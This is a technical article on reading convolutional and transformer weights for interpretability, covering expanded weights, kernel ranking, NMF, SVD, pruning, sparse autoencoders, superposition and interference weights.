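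The linearized network gives −2 for every input, so it cannot distinguish a boundary from a blank wall. *Visualizing Weights* shows a real case in conv2d2:89. This neuron has large weights to the high-low frequency detectors, but its expanded weights to 3b:345 are nearly zero. Imperfect cancellation could be even more misleading. If the weight from *Q* were 0.8 instead of 1, the expanded weights would be 0.2 and −0.2, and a reader might conclude that the neuron responds slightly more to fine texture on the left.

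*High-Low Frequency Detectors* argues that linearization gives a reasonable idea of how earlier neurons would affect later ones if the neurons in between had fired, but does not present it as a good model of the network's behaviour. That condition explains both outcomes. In the colour example, the neurons in between respond to colour in the same way, so their contributions add up. In the boundary example, expanding the weights assumes that *P* and *Q* are active together, but no values of *L* and *R* can make this happen.

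One precaution that needs only the weights is to add up the positive and negative routes separately. In the example, this gives +1 and −1 from each side instead of a single 0, which shows that the routes have cancelled but not when each one is active.

### Gradients that keep the ReLU

*Visualizing Weights* proposes three alternatives and leaves their details to a later article. All three use gradients of the original network, in which an inactive ReLU blocks the routes through it.

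One approach is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons, which the article calls the "best case" excitation. In the example, it is +1 from each side, so neither influence disappears. However, each maximum applies only in its own situation. Combining the two would suggest that fine texture on both sides excites the boundary detector most, but the table gives an output of 0 for that case. The best case may also require an input that photographs rarely or never produce, and it can be hard to find in a deep network because it depends on which combinations of ReLUs can be active at once.

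Another approach is to compute the gradient for a particular image. *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (2019) explains why this works. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, and each max-pooling step selects one cell. Once these are fixed, the remaining computation is linear. A photograph with fine texture on the left then gives the correct weights, +1 and −1, but another photograph gives the opposite ones, and an evenly textured surface gives zeros. A zero can therefore mean that a connection is unimportant or that it was switched off for that photograph.

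This gives up the main attraction of reading weights. A weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) distinguish explaining a model's behaviour on a specific example from analysing its circuits globally, and regard getting from the first to the second as a central difficulty.

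The remaining proposal is to collect gradients over many images and factor them into a few major cases. In the example, the collection would consist mostly of the pairs (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (0, 0). Averaging them would make them cancel again if both kinds of boundary were equally common. A factorization that only adds patterns together needs a separate pattern for each kind of boundary. The result depends on which images are used, so a rare case may not get its own pattern. Somebody also still has to work out what each pattern represents.

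*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* tests a related idea, but groups the images first instead of factoring the gradients. For each image, it scores a kernel by multiplying the kernel's output by the target neuron's gradient with respect to that output. It takes absolute values before averaging over positions, so opposite influences can't cancel, but the score no longer distinguishes excitation from inhibition. It then adds the scores over a group of images and removes the kernels with low totals.

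For a circle detector in AlexNet, the researchers kept only the kernels that mattered for one arc. The reduced network still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. They made a second reduced network for an arc at a different angle, and less than a tenth of the two networks' combined kernels appeared in both. In another AlexNet neuron, responses to terrier faces and to metal cylinders also depended on separable sets of kernels. When the researchers split the same images into two random groups instead, the kernels that mattered for each group were nearly identical, so splitting the images did not itself cause the separation. These results support the assumption that one neuron can have several distinct cases, each with its own route through the network. A single set of expanded weights would merge these cases.

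Some recent work tries to combine general and image-specific descriptions by training an additional model. Transcoders are networks that imitate part of another network's computation using features, only a few of which are active at once. They let researchers split one feature's influence on another into a fixed part, which comes from the weights, and a part that depends on the input. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the fixed weights of transcoders that span several layers to build a graph of concepts in vision transformers, and its method can also extract a circuit for an individual image. Because these weights belong to the transcoders, the graph's reliability depends on how accurately they imitate the vision transformer.

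## Choosing among thousands of weights

The car neuron 4c:447 has 512 kernels of 5×5 expanded weights from mixed4b, or 12,800 weights in total. The figure by Olah and colleagues shows three of these kernels, which hold 75 weights, or 0.6% of the total. One person could look through all 512 kernels in an afternoon. But mixed4c has 512 neurons, so 512×512 = 262,144 kernels connect the two layers, and viewing them all at ten seconds each would take about 730 hours. Anyone who reads weights therefore has to pick a few or find a way to summarize them all.

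### Ranking kernels by size

The Circuits researchers generally look at the largest weights. To compare whole kernels, they use the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

$$\lVert W_{c,k}\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{dx}\sum_{dy}W[dx,dy,c,k]^2}$$

Squaring stops positive and negative weights from cancelling. The windows kernel in the 3×3 car example has three weights of 1 and three of −1, which add up to 0, but its norm is √6, or about 2.4.

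The same ranking works in the other direction, to find which later neurons use a feature. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks the neurons of mixed3b by the norm of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors, and finds that eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries. The article calls boundary detection by far the detectors' main use. Eight out of 20 is modest support for that claim, although the other uses it lists, such as curves, bumps and textures, are more scattered.

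A figure with three kernels may show only those that fit the interpretation. The Circuits researchers therefore published an interactive display for the first five layers. Clicking on a neuron shows the 50 neurons in the previous layer with the strongest connections to it, and the 50 in the next layer. Readers can check whether a published kernel is among the strongest and whether other strong kernels contradict the interpretation. For a neuron in mixed3b, the display covers 50 of the 256 inputs from mixed3a. The display guards against selective examples, but not against faults in the ranking.

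The main fault of ranking by kernel norm, which rescaling exposes, is that the norm does not reflect how active the input neuron becomes. Suppose neuron A has a weight of 2 and a typical activation of 0.3 where its feature is present, while neuron B has a weight of 0.5 and a typical activation of 4. A adds 0.6 to the total and B adds 2, but ranking by norm puts A first.

One remedy is to multiply each kernel by how much its input's activation varies across images. This is better than using the average activation, because an input that is always at 5 adds the same amount to every total, as a bias does, and cannot help tell images apart. The ranking then depends on the images used to measure the activations, so a feature that is rare in them will rank low even if its weights are large.

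### Summarizing the weights with a few factors

Many kernels repeat the same few layouts, so another option is to describe them together. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. The standard objective, given in Aalto University's *Non-negative Matrix and Tensor Factorization*, is to minimize the difference between the table and the product while keeping every entry of both factors at zero or above.

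For weights, let each row of the table *V* stand for an input channel *c*, and each column for a position *p* in the window of an output neuron. The Circuits researchers use a one-sided version:

$$\min_{A\geq 0,\;S}\;\sum_{c}\sum_{p}\Big(V_{cp}-\sum_{r}A_{cr}\,S_{rp}\Big)^2$$

Here *A_cr* is how strongly input channel *c* belongs to factor *r*, and *S_rp* is the weight of that factor at position *p*. Only *A* has to be non-negative. The spatial part *S* can have either sign, so the product can represent inhibitory weights.

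A small table shows what the constraint on *A* does. Four input neurons connect to a detector with three positions:

```
                   left  centre  right
fine texture 1       2      0     -2
fine texture 2       1      0     -1
smooth texture 1    -2      0      2
smooth texture 2    -1      0      1
```

If *A* could contain negative numbers, a single factor with the layout (1, 0, −1), multiplied by 2, 1, −2 and −1, would reproduce the whole table. It would group fine and smooth textures together with opposite signs. When *A* is non-negative, reproducing the table exactly takes two factors, one with the layout (1, 0, −1) for the fine textures and one with (−1, 0, 1) for the smooth ones. Each factor is then easier to label because it contains only neurons that act in the same way.

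Ludwig Schubert applied this factorization to six high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. With 192 input channels in conv2d2 and nine positions for each of the six detectors, the table has 192×54 = 10,368 entries. Two factors take only 192×2 + 2×54 = 492 numbers. People usually factorize a table this way to save space, and the research institute AudioLabs describes the product as a compressed version of the original table.

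One factor turned out to combine neurons for high frequencies (fine texture) and the other neurons for low frequencies (smooth texture). *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists five neurons for each factor, with their contributions, and repeats the analysis one layer further back:

| Factor | Contributions of conv2d2 neurons | Contributions of conv2d1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
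| Low frequency | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

The contributions fall slowly, so no single neuron could replace either group. Numbers are comparable only within the same factor, because doubling a factor's contributions and halving its spatial weights leaves the product unchanged. The values 0.93 and 0.44 therefore don't show that high frequencies matter twice as much.

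The two factors have nearly opposite spatial weights, as the individual kernels suggest. The six detectors differ mainly in how this layout is oriented.

To check the labels against more than the weights, the researchers also drew patterns of a single frequency, rotated them, and computed each factor's response. The responses depended on the frequency and hardly at all on the orientation, as we would expect from the labels.

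A bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a already forces the weights into a product of two smaller arrays, much like the product that NMF looks for, so the result could come from the architecture. However, the researchers found similar pairs of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, and they report finding them in networks without such a bottleneck.

Some neurons fit the expected pattern less well. For example, conv2d2:181 detects a contrast between textures, so the researchers expected its kernel to 3a:70 to have a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, it contributes like an ordinary high-frequency neuron. Their tentative explanation is that the neuron may respond more strongly to high frequencies.

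*Visualizing Weights* lists three drawbacks of factoring:

- A factor can mix different things. In the basic version of the method, one factor of a boundary detector contains high-low frequency detectors for both arrangements, because the boundary detector treats them alike. Labelling that factor is harder than labelling the neurons in it.
- Factors do not line up with the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. Suppose a factor adds up two neurons whose totals are 3 and −3. The totals add up to 0, but the neurons output 3 and 0, so the factor's value is 3. Adding the neurons' incoming kernels together would give the wrong answer.
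- Each neuron gets its own set of factors. The six detectors share theirs, but an unrelated neuron would not, and a description of the whole network would have to translate every factor back into neurons.

The order of the factors is also arbitrary, so *Weight Banding* uses an extra rule in its three-colour displays to give matching factors the same colour in different neurons.

### What the small weights do together

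Ranking and factoring both leave out a long tail of small weights. *Visualizing Weights* says "We don't know" how much these weights matter, but suggests that they could be important because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. A secondary response might depend on weights that look negligible next to those for the main one.

Small weights of the same sizes can together dominate a neuron or hardly affect it, depending on their signs. Suppose that 50 of a neuron's 512 inputs have a weight of 1 and the other 462 have a weight of 0.2. The large weights account for 73% of the sum of squares, which would usually be considered a good summary. But if every input had an activation of 1 and all the weights were positive, the large weights would add 50 to the total and the small ones 92. If the small weights had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel, and their sum would typically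 be around 4, either positive or negative.

Some small weights may also have no useful function and exist only because features share neurons. Omitting those weights would make the description more accurate. To find out which weights matter, researchers have to measure how the network behaves on images.

### Pruning a network down to one neuron

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* measures importance this way. The goal is to keep as few kernels as possible while changing one target neuron's activations as little as possible. The researchers do not retrain the network, so whatever remains was already there. They cannot try every combination of kernels, so they score each kernel individually and keep the highest-scoring ones.

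One of their scores uses the target's activation *f* and averages the following over the weights *w* of a kernel:

$$\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\right|$$

For a weight that leads directly into an active target neuron, the gradient at one position is the input's activation. The score is then the size of the weight times the activation, which corrects the ranking of neurons A and B above. For earlier layers, the gradient also depends on everything between the weight and the target. A kernel with a weight of 5 has little effect on the target if it leads to a neuron whose connection to the target is only 0.01, but a ranking by size would still keep it.

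The researchers compared three gradient-based scores with the average size of a kernel's weights. They used AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, plus an AlexNet trained with a penalty that pushes groups of weights towards zero. For 60 neurons in each network, they computed scores from 2,000 ImageNet photographs, kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that lead to the neuron, and correlated the neuron's activations before and after pruning. All three gradient-based scores did better than size, even in the network trained with the penalty.

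The most striking example is channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. A circuit with only 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it in the original network produced activations highly correlated with the original ones. The circuit mainly detects a magenta dot at the middle right of the window, although the neuron's feature visualization makes the feature look far more complicated.

Not every neuron simplifies this well. When the researchers pruned circuits for all 896 neurons in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, some circuits still worked with 0.1% of their kernels, while others deteriorated quickly. Correlation also ignores scale, so a circuit that always produced a tenth of the original activation would still have a perfect correlation, even though the next layer would receive a much weaker signal. The method does address the paper's own criticism of the three-kernel car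 figure, because it measures how much of the neuron's behaviour remains.

### Directions that a layer amplifies

Singular value decomposition (SVD) picks out patterns across many channels instead of individual kernels. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, put all the weights into one output neuron in a single row, so a layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3×3 kernels becomes a matrix with 512 rows and 4,608 columns. If *v* lists the activations in one window, the decomposition of the matrix *M* gives

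$$M v=\sum_i s_i\,\langle v,v_i\rangle\,u_i$$

The term ⟨*v*, *v_i*⟩ measures how well the window matches an input pattern *v_i*. The layer scales that match by the singular value *s_i* and sends the result to a combination of output channels, *u_i*. A researcher can start with the largest singular values and interpret their patterns using feature visualization and photographs.

This gives one set of patterns for the whole layer instead of separate factors for every neuron. It also keeps the list short. The second to thirteenth layers of VGG-16 have between 64 and 512 singular values each, while another common way of turning a convolution into a matrix, which includes every position of the image, gives between 1.6 and 6.4 million. Praggastis and colleagues also cite a result that, in fully connected networks, only inputs close to the patterns with the largest singular values remain strong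 after a ReLU, which is an argument for studying those patterns first.

But singular values share the main weakness of ranking by size. If two input channels have patterns with singular values of 2 and 1, rescaling the second channel so that its outgoing weights grow tenfold changes the values to 2 and 10 and reverses their order. The patterns can also contain both positive and negative values, so for the high-low frequency detectors SVD would tend to merge the two texture groups that one-sided NMF separates. Praggastis and colleagues illustrate their method with examples, such as a pattern shared by two dog photographs, but do not test whether the selected patterns are enough to reproduce a neuron's behaviour.

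### Circuits from activations

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, find connections without looking at the weights. Their method starts from one image and works forwards:

1. Find neurons whose activation on this image is in the top 1% for the whole dataset. Each one becomes the root of a circuit.
2. Set the root neuron to zero and measure how much each neuron in the next layer falls. Ignore any that rise.
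3. Compare the images that most strongly activate the root with those that most strongly activate each candidate, and compute the share they have in common.
4. Connect the root to candidates that fall unusually far and share more images with it than the average neuron in their layer.
5. Repeat from the new neurons until there are no further connections.

For a photograph of a scoreboard, this produced 17 circuits in a ResNet50, including ones for sky, flags and clocks. To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues switched off all their neurons on 100 ImageNet images and measured the average logit, the network's score for a category before it becomes a probability. They compared this with switching off equally many neurons at random, or only neurons outside the circuits:

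| Network | No neurons off | Random neurons off | Circuit neurons off | Neurons outside the circuits off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter for these images. But each circuit starts from an exceptionally active neuron, and switching off active neurons should do more damage than switching off random ones, many of which are barely active. A fairer baseline would use equally active neurons chosen without regard to their connections. In a separate test, an earlier gradient-based method ranked connections by importance slightly better than the paper's method did, although the earlier method produces only one circuit per category.

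In a survey, 33 people rated the circuits 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering its various concepts. This is evidence that people find the circuits meaningful, but not that the circuits describe the network correctly.

The method leaves out two things that a kernel shows about how a neuron works. It omits inhibition because step 2 ignores neurons that rise, so it would not show that windows at the bottom inhibit the car neuron. It also omits position because it reduces each connection to a single strength. It could show that windows and wheels both contribute to the car neuron, but not that the windows belong on top. The method is better suited to finding connections whose kernels are worth reading than to replacing the kernels.

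### Training with few non-zero weights

All these methods try to simplify an existing network. *Visualizing Weights* suggested that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, might remove the problem of small weights, but said it was speculative whether findings about them would apply to ordinary networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have since tested the idea at OpenAI on transformers, the architecture used for most language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

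OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) trained small models on Python code. After every training step, it kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number it kept. This method also selects weights by size, but unlike deleting small weights after training, it lets the remaining weights adapt to the loss of the others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. The paper reports that each neuron has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network.

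Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two continuations of a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing every activation outside the circuit with its average. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could examine them all, which is hardly feasible with the car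 neuron's 12,800 weights.

Other circuits are less tidy. One that counts nested brackets has 283 connections in its main components and another 1,217 in parts that the simplified description omits. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. In harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

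Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights over a broad range of text, because a circuit for one task does not show what its weights do on other text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. A rule is good if the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect and the second at most 25%, reliably on new text.

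| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they have the same architecture. It supports the hope that sparsity makes individual weights easier to interpret. Most of the remaining weights have no reliable rule, although about a quarter of those with large effects in the sparse models do. In all four models, the effects of single weights ranged over four orders of magnitude, and the weakest were too small to distinguish from measurement noise. Researchers can't assume that the weakest weights are safe to ignore, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed only one weight at a time, and hundreds of weights with negligible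 individual effects can have a large effect together, as in the example with 462 small weights.

Some researchers are trying to get similar benefits from ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test showed a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead splits the weight matrices of trained transformers into sparse factors.

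There is less evidence for convolutional networks. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) looks for groups of weight changes such that a few groups are enough to explain how the output for any one example responds to the weights. The method recovered known subnetworks almost perfectly in toy models, and the researchers also applied it to a convolutional network. In the AlexNet trained with a penalty on its weights, gradient-based scores still found better circuits than weight size did.

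## Neurons with several meanings and large weights with no function

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rule out that it detects a subtle property all three share, because its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. The neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way aren't polysemantic, because every case is a dog's head.

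A single kernel connects two neurons, however many things each responds to. If both respond to five things, the kernel stands for 5×5 = 25 connections, and nobody can consider or change one of them separately. Suppose that 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, has a positive kernel to a later neuron that responds to sports cars and teapots. The kernel may have formed because car fronts are evidence for sports cars. But the same weights also make cat faces and cat legs count as evidence for sports cars, and make all three inputs count as evidence for teapots. Only one of the six connections makes sense, and the network needs other weights to compensate for the other five.

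In the 2020 talk, Olah leaves open how common such neurons are and whether some features stay hidden because they are always small parts of many neurons. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* groups images before pruning, which can separate the target neuron's meanings, but the remaining kernels may still take input from polysemantic neurons.

### A car feature spread over dog neurons

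Mixed4c has a clean car detector, 4c:447, which combines windows and wheels. Olah and colleagues found that mixed4d has no car neuron of its own and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition, and argue that the mixing is in some sense deliberate, because a network that couldn't separate cars from dogs would not have a clean car neuron in mixed4c. This is a good argument about the car feature, but it rests on a single circuit.

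The likely benefit is that sharing saves neurons. Take two neurons, *p* and *q*, and three features. Terriers activate *p*, spaniels activate *q*, and cars activate both. The next layer can recover all three:

$$\text{car}=\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1),\quad \text{terrier}=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q),\quad \text{spaniel}=\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$$

| Photograph | *p* | *q* | Car | Terrier | Spaniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
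| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spaniel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier and car | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Terrier and spaniel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme is exact when a photograph contains only one of the three. A terrier next to a car doubles the car score, and a terrier next to a spaniel is detected as a car, with neither dog detected. If such combinations are rare in the training images, accepting these errors is better than using an extra neuron.

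A layer with *n* neurons has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but Olah and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Larger layers therefore have more room for features that overlap only slightly.

Superposition can lead to a wrong reading even when the label and the weight are both correct. The weight from *p* to the car score is positive, and almost everything that activates *p* might be a terrier. Someone who labelled *p* a terrier detector would then wrongly conclude that the network treats terriers as evidence for cars.

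### Weights between directions

The usual repair is to look for the directions in which features lie and to recompute the weights between those directions. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from a layer's activations. At each position of the image, it approximates the list of activations *x* by a constant plus a combination of directions *d_i*:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The number *f_i*(*x*) says how active feature *i* is. There are more directions than neurons, so many combinations would fit equally well, and training has to favour one. A common method is to minimize

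$$\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

with directions of length 1 and no negative *f_i*. The second term penalizes the total activity. In the example with two neurons, a car gives *x* = (1, 1). Describing it as a terrier plus a spaniel takes a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas a separate car direction, (0.71, 0.71), needs only 1.41. If cars are common enough in the data, the penalty therefore favours giving them a direction of their own.

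With directions for both layers, the weight between feature *i* in the earlier layer and feature *j* in the later one is

$$V_{ij}[dx,dy]=\sum_c\sum_k d_i[c]\;W[dx,dy,c,k]\;e_j[k]$$

Here *d_i*[*c*] is how strongly feature *i* appears in channel *c*, and *e_j*[*k*] is how much channel *k* counts when the autoencoder detects feature *j*. The result is called a virtual weight. If both features are single neurons, only one term remains and the formula gives the ordinary kernel. Olah and colleagues included the rule in their 2020 glossary, for directions in general. For features found by an autoencoder it is an approximation, because the autoencoder's input is the later layer's activations after the ReLU, and the formula, like expanded weights, leaves out the ReLU.

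### Features in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favoring positions with large activations so that the autoencoders would not use most of their capacity on backgrounds. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the 5×5 branch and looked for 768 features, eight times as many as the branch's 96 neurons.

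The clearest result was for curve detectors. The neurons found in 2020 leave gaps between some orientations. Gorton measured responses to drawn curves of many orientations and radii and found new features that fill several of these gaps, along with others that closely match the known neurons. Drawn curves are a good test because the autoencoder was trained on photographs.

Other neurons split into several features:

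- Researchers had been unable to categorize neuron 44 of conv2d1. It contributes to features for brightness gradients in several orientations, for colour contrast, and for more complex edge patterns.
- Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated a general boundary detector from one for fur in the same orientation.
- Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both.

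Gorton suspected that the third feature of 3b:359 was a fault of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty *λ*. The maximum activation of this double feature fell, and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and presents examples instead of a systematic count.

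In an appendix, Gorton reports that many features in mixed3b are spread across branches. He had expected each feature to stay within one branch, since one kernel size should suit it best. With autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b, the most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weights in the 5×5 branch, while others had almost none there. In a preliminary experiment on mixed5b, most features were spread out. A feature spread across branches collects its input through kernels of several sizes, so an autoencoder trained on one branch would miss part of it.

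Bozoukov therefore trained on whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, with 16 features per neuron and exactly 32 features active at a time. The resulting circuit resembles the dog-head circuit of 2020. Features in mixed4b for animals facing left and right both lead to an animal feature in mixed4c, which leads to features in mixed4d for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. About 40% of the mixed4c feature's norm is in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. An evenly spread feature would have 12.5% there if the share counts absolute weights, but 35% if it compares square roots of summed squares, so how remarkable the 40% is depends on the norm used. The study shows pictures of the circuit's features but not the spatial layout of the virtual weights, so it doesn't establish where in a window the left-facing and right-facing features affect the animal feature.

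Bozoukov also reports that Gorton found interpretable features behind polysemantic neurons in mixed5b, the last layer before the final averaging, and a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. Results on newer convolutional networks are mixed. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a ConvNeXt to classify aircraft and decomposed its last feature stage. Some of the resulting features were interpretable, but others still responded to several things.

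### Five features in two dimensions

Even perfect features do not make every large virtual weight meaningful. Suppose that a network must copy five features, but has to pass them through only two numbers. It gives each feature an arrow of length 1 in a plane, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon, in the order dog, car, flower, boat, clock. To read the features out again, it compares the two numbers with the same five arrows. If *W* is the 2×5 matrix whose columns are the arrows, the output is

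$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}W\,x+b)$$

and the virtual weights are the entries of *W*<sup>T</sup>*W*. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

| | To dog | To car | To flower | To boat | To clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From dog | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

The other four rows have the same pattern, shifted. Copying needs only five connections, one from each feature to itself, but there are 25 virtual weights. The other 20 appear because five arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. The negative ones are almost as large as the useful weights, so a reader who judged weights by their size would wrongly conclude that the dog feature strongly inhibits the flower and boat features.

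With a bias of −0.31, the network handles one feature at a time correctly, if somewhat weakly:

| Input (each with activation 1) | Dog | Car | Flower | Boat | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and flower | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only a dog is present, the weight of −0.81 to flowers has no effect, because the flower output would be zero anyway. When a dog and a flower are both present, the same weight helps to erase both outputs, leaving only a weak car output. Interference weights are virtual weights, like this one, that are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

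Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes how the problem spreads to weights between two different layers. Let *W\*_ij* be the ideal weight from feature *i* to feature *j*, and let *u* and *v* be the feature directions in the earlier and later layer. If the network's weights are the sum of all the ideal connections, each written in these directions, then the virtual weight from feature *k* to feature *l* is

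$$V_{kl}=\sum_{i,j}W^{*}_{ij}\,\langle u_i,u_k\rangle\,\langle v_j,v_l\rangle$$

Each ideal weight leaks into every other connection in proportion to the overlap between their inputs and the overlap between their outputs. Suppose that wheels should excite cars with a weight of 1, that the directions for wheels and petals overlap by 0.3, and that those for cars and dogs overlap by 0.4. Petals then excite dogs with a weight of 0.3 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.12, only because of these overlaps. Some leaks are useful. If wheels overlapped with snouts instead of petals, the same 0.12 would reinforce a connection from snouts to dogs that the network needs.

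### Interference in a toy model

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues trained the copying network with 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and 20 dimensions. Copying requires 100 of the network's 10,000 virtual weights. They classified each weight by removing it and measuring the change in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A weight has a function if removing it raises the loss.

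They also trained the same network again from another random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other, because each network had arranged its features differently. Researchers who can match features between two networks can use this difference to recognize interference without measuring the loss. After longer training, the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the networks.

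Size distinguishes useful weights from interference weights fairly well in a copying task, but not in general. The two kinds overlapped in size when the network had to approximate a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that reproduced what they had seen in a language model, and they ask readers to treat the note as preliminary. The note shows that superposition can produce large interference weights, but not how common they are in practice.

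They hesitate to call interference weights measurement errors because the connections are real and affect the output. One hypothesis is that these weights contribute to adversarial examples, so someone studying how a small change to a picture could fool a network may need the weights that another reader would discard.

### Interference in a small language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. The model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its parts exchange information through a shared list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained a transcoder to replace part of the layer with 4,096 sparser features, then computed every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores.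 This produced about 331 million weights, over a hundred times as many as the model's own parameters.

In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. On the direct path from the current token to the output scores, the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

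To find such cases, the researchers measured two properties. The helpfulness of a weight is the average rise in the loss when they remove it, and is negative for a harmful weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a weight *w* from a source with activation *s* to an output token with predicted probability *p*, they estimate it as

$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

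where 𝔼 is the average over the text. With *s* = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125, or 28 times as much. A large weight can thus be ineffective because other paths have already made its target implausible. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and sorting by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place.

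The size of a virtual weight does not reliably indicate whether it is helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights go to the first bytes of Chinese characters and are helpful. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, the largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude. Effectiveness is a better indicator than size. The most effective weights are all helpful, although helpful and harmful weights are still mixed in the middle of the range.

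Harmful weights were common, but their effects were small. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. The remaining 40% or so were harmful on average, though many of these averages were too close to zero to be certain. In total, the helpful effects were about 13 times as large as the harmful ones.

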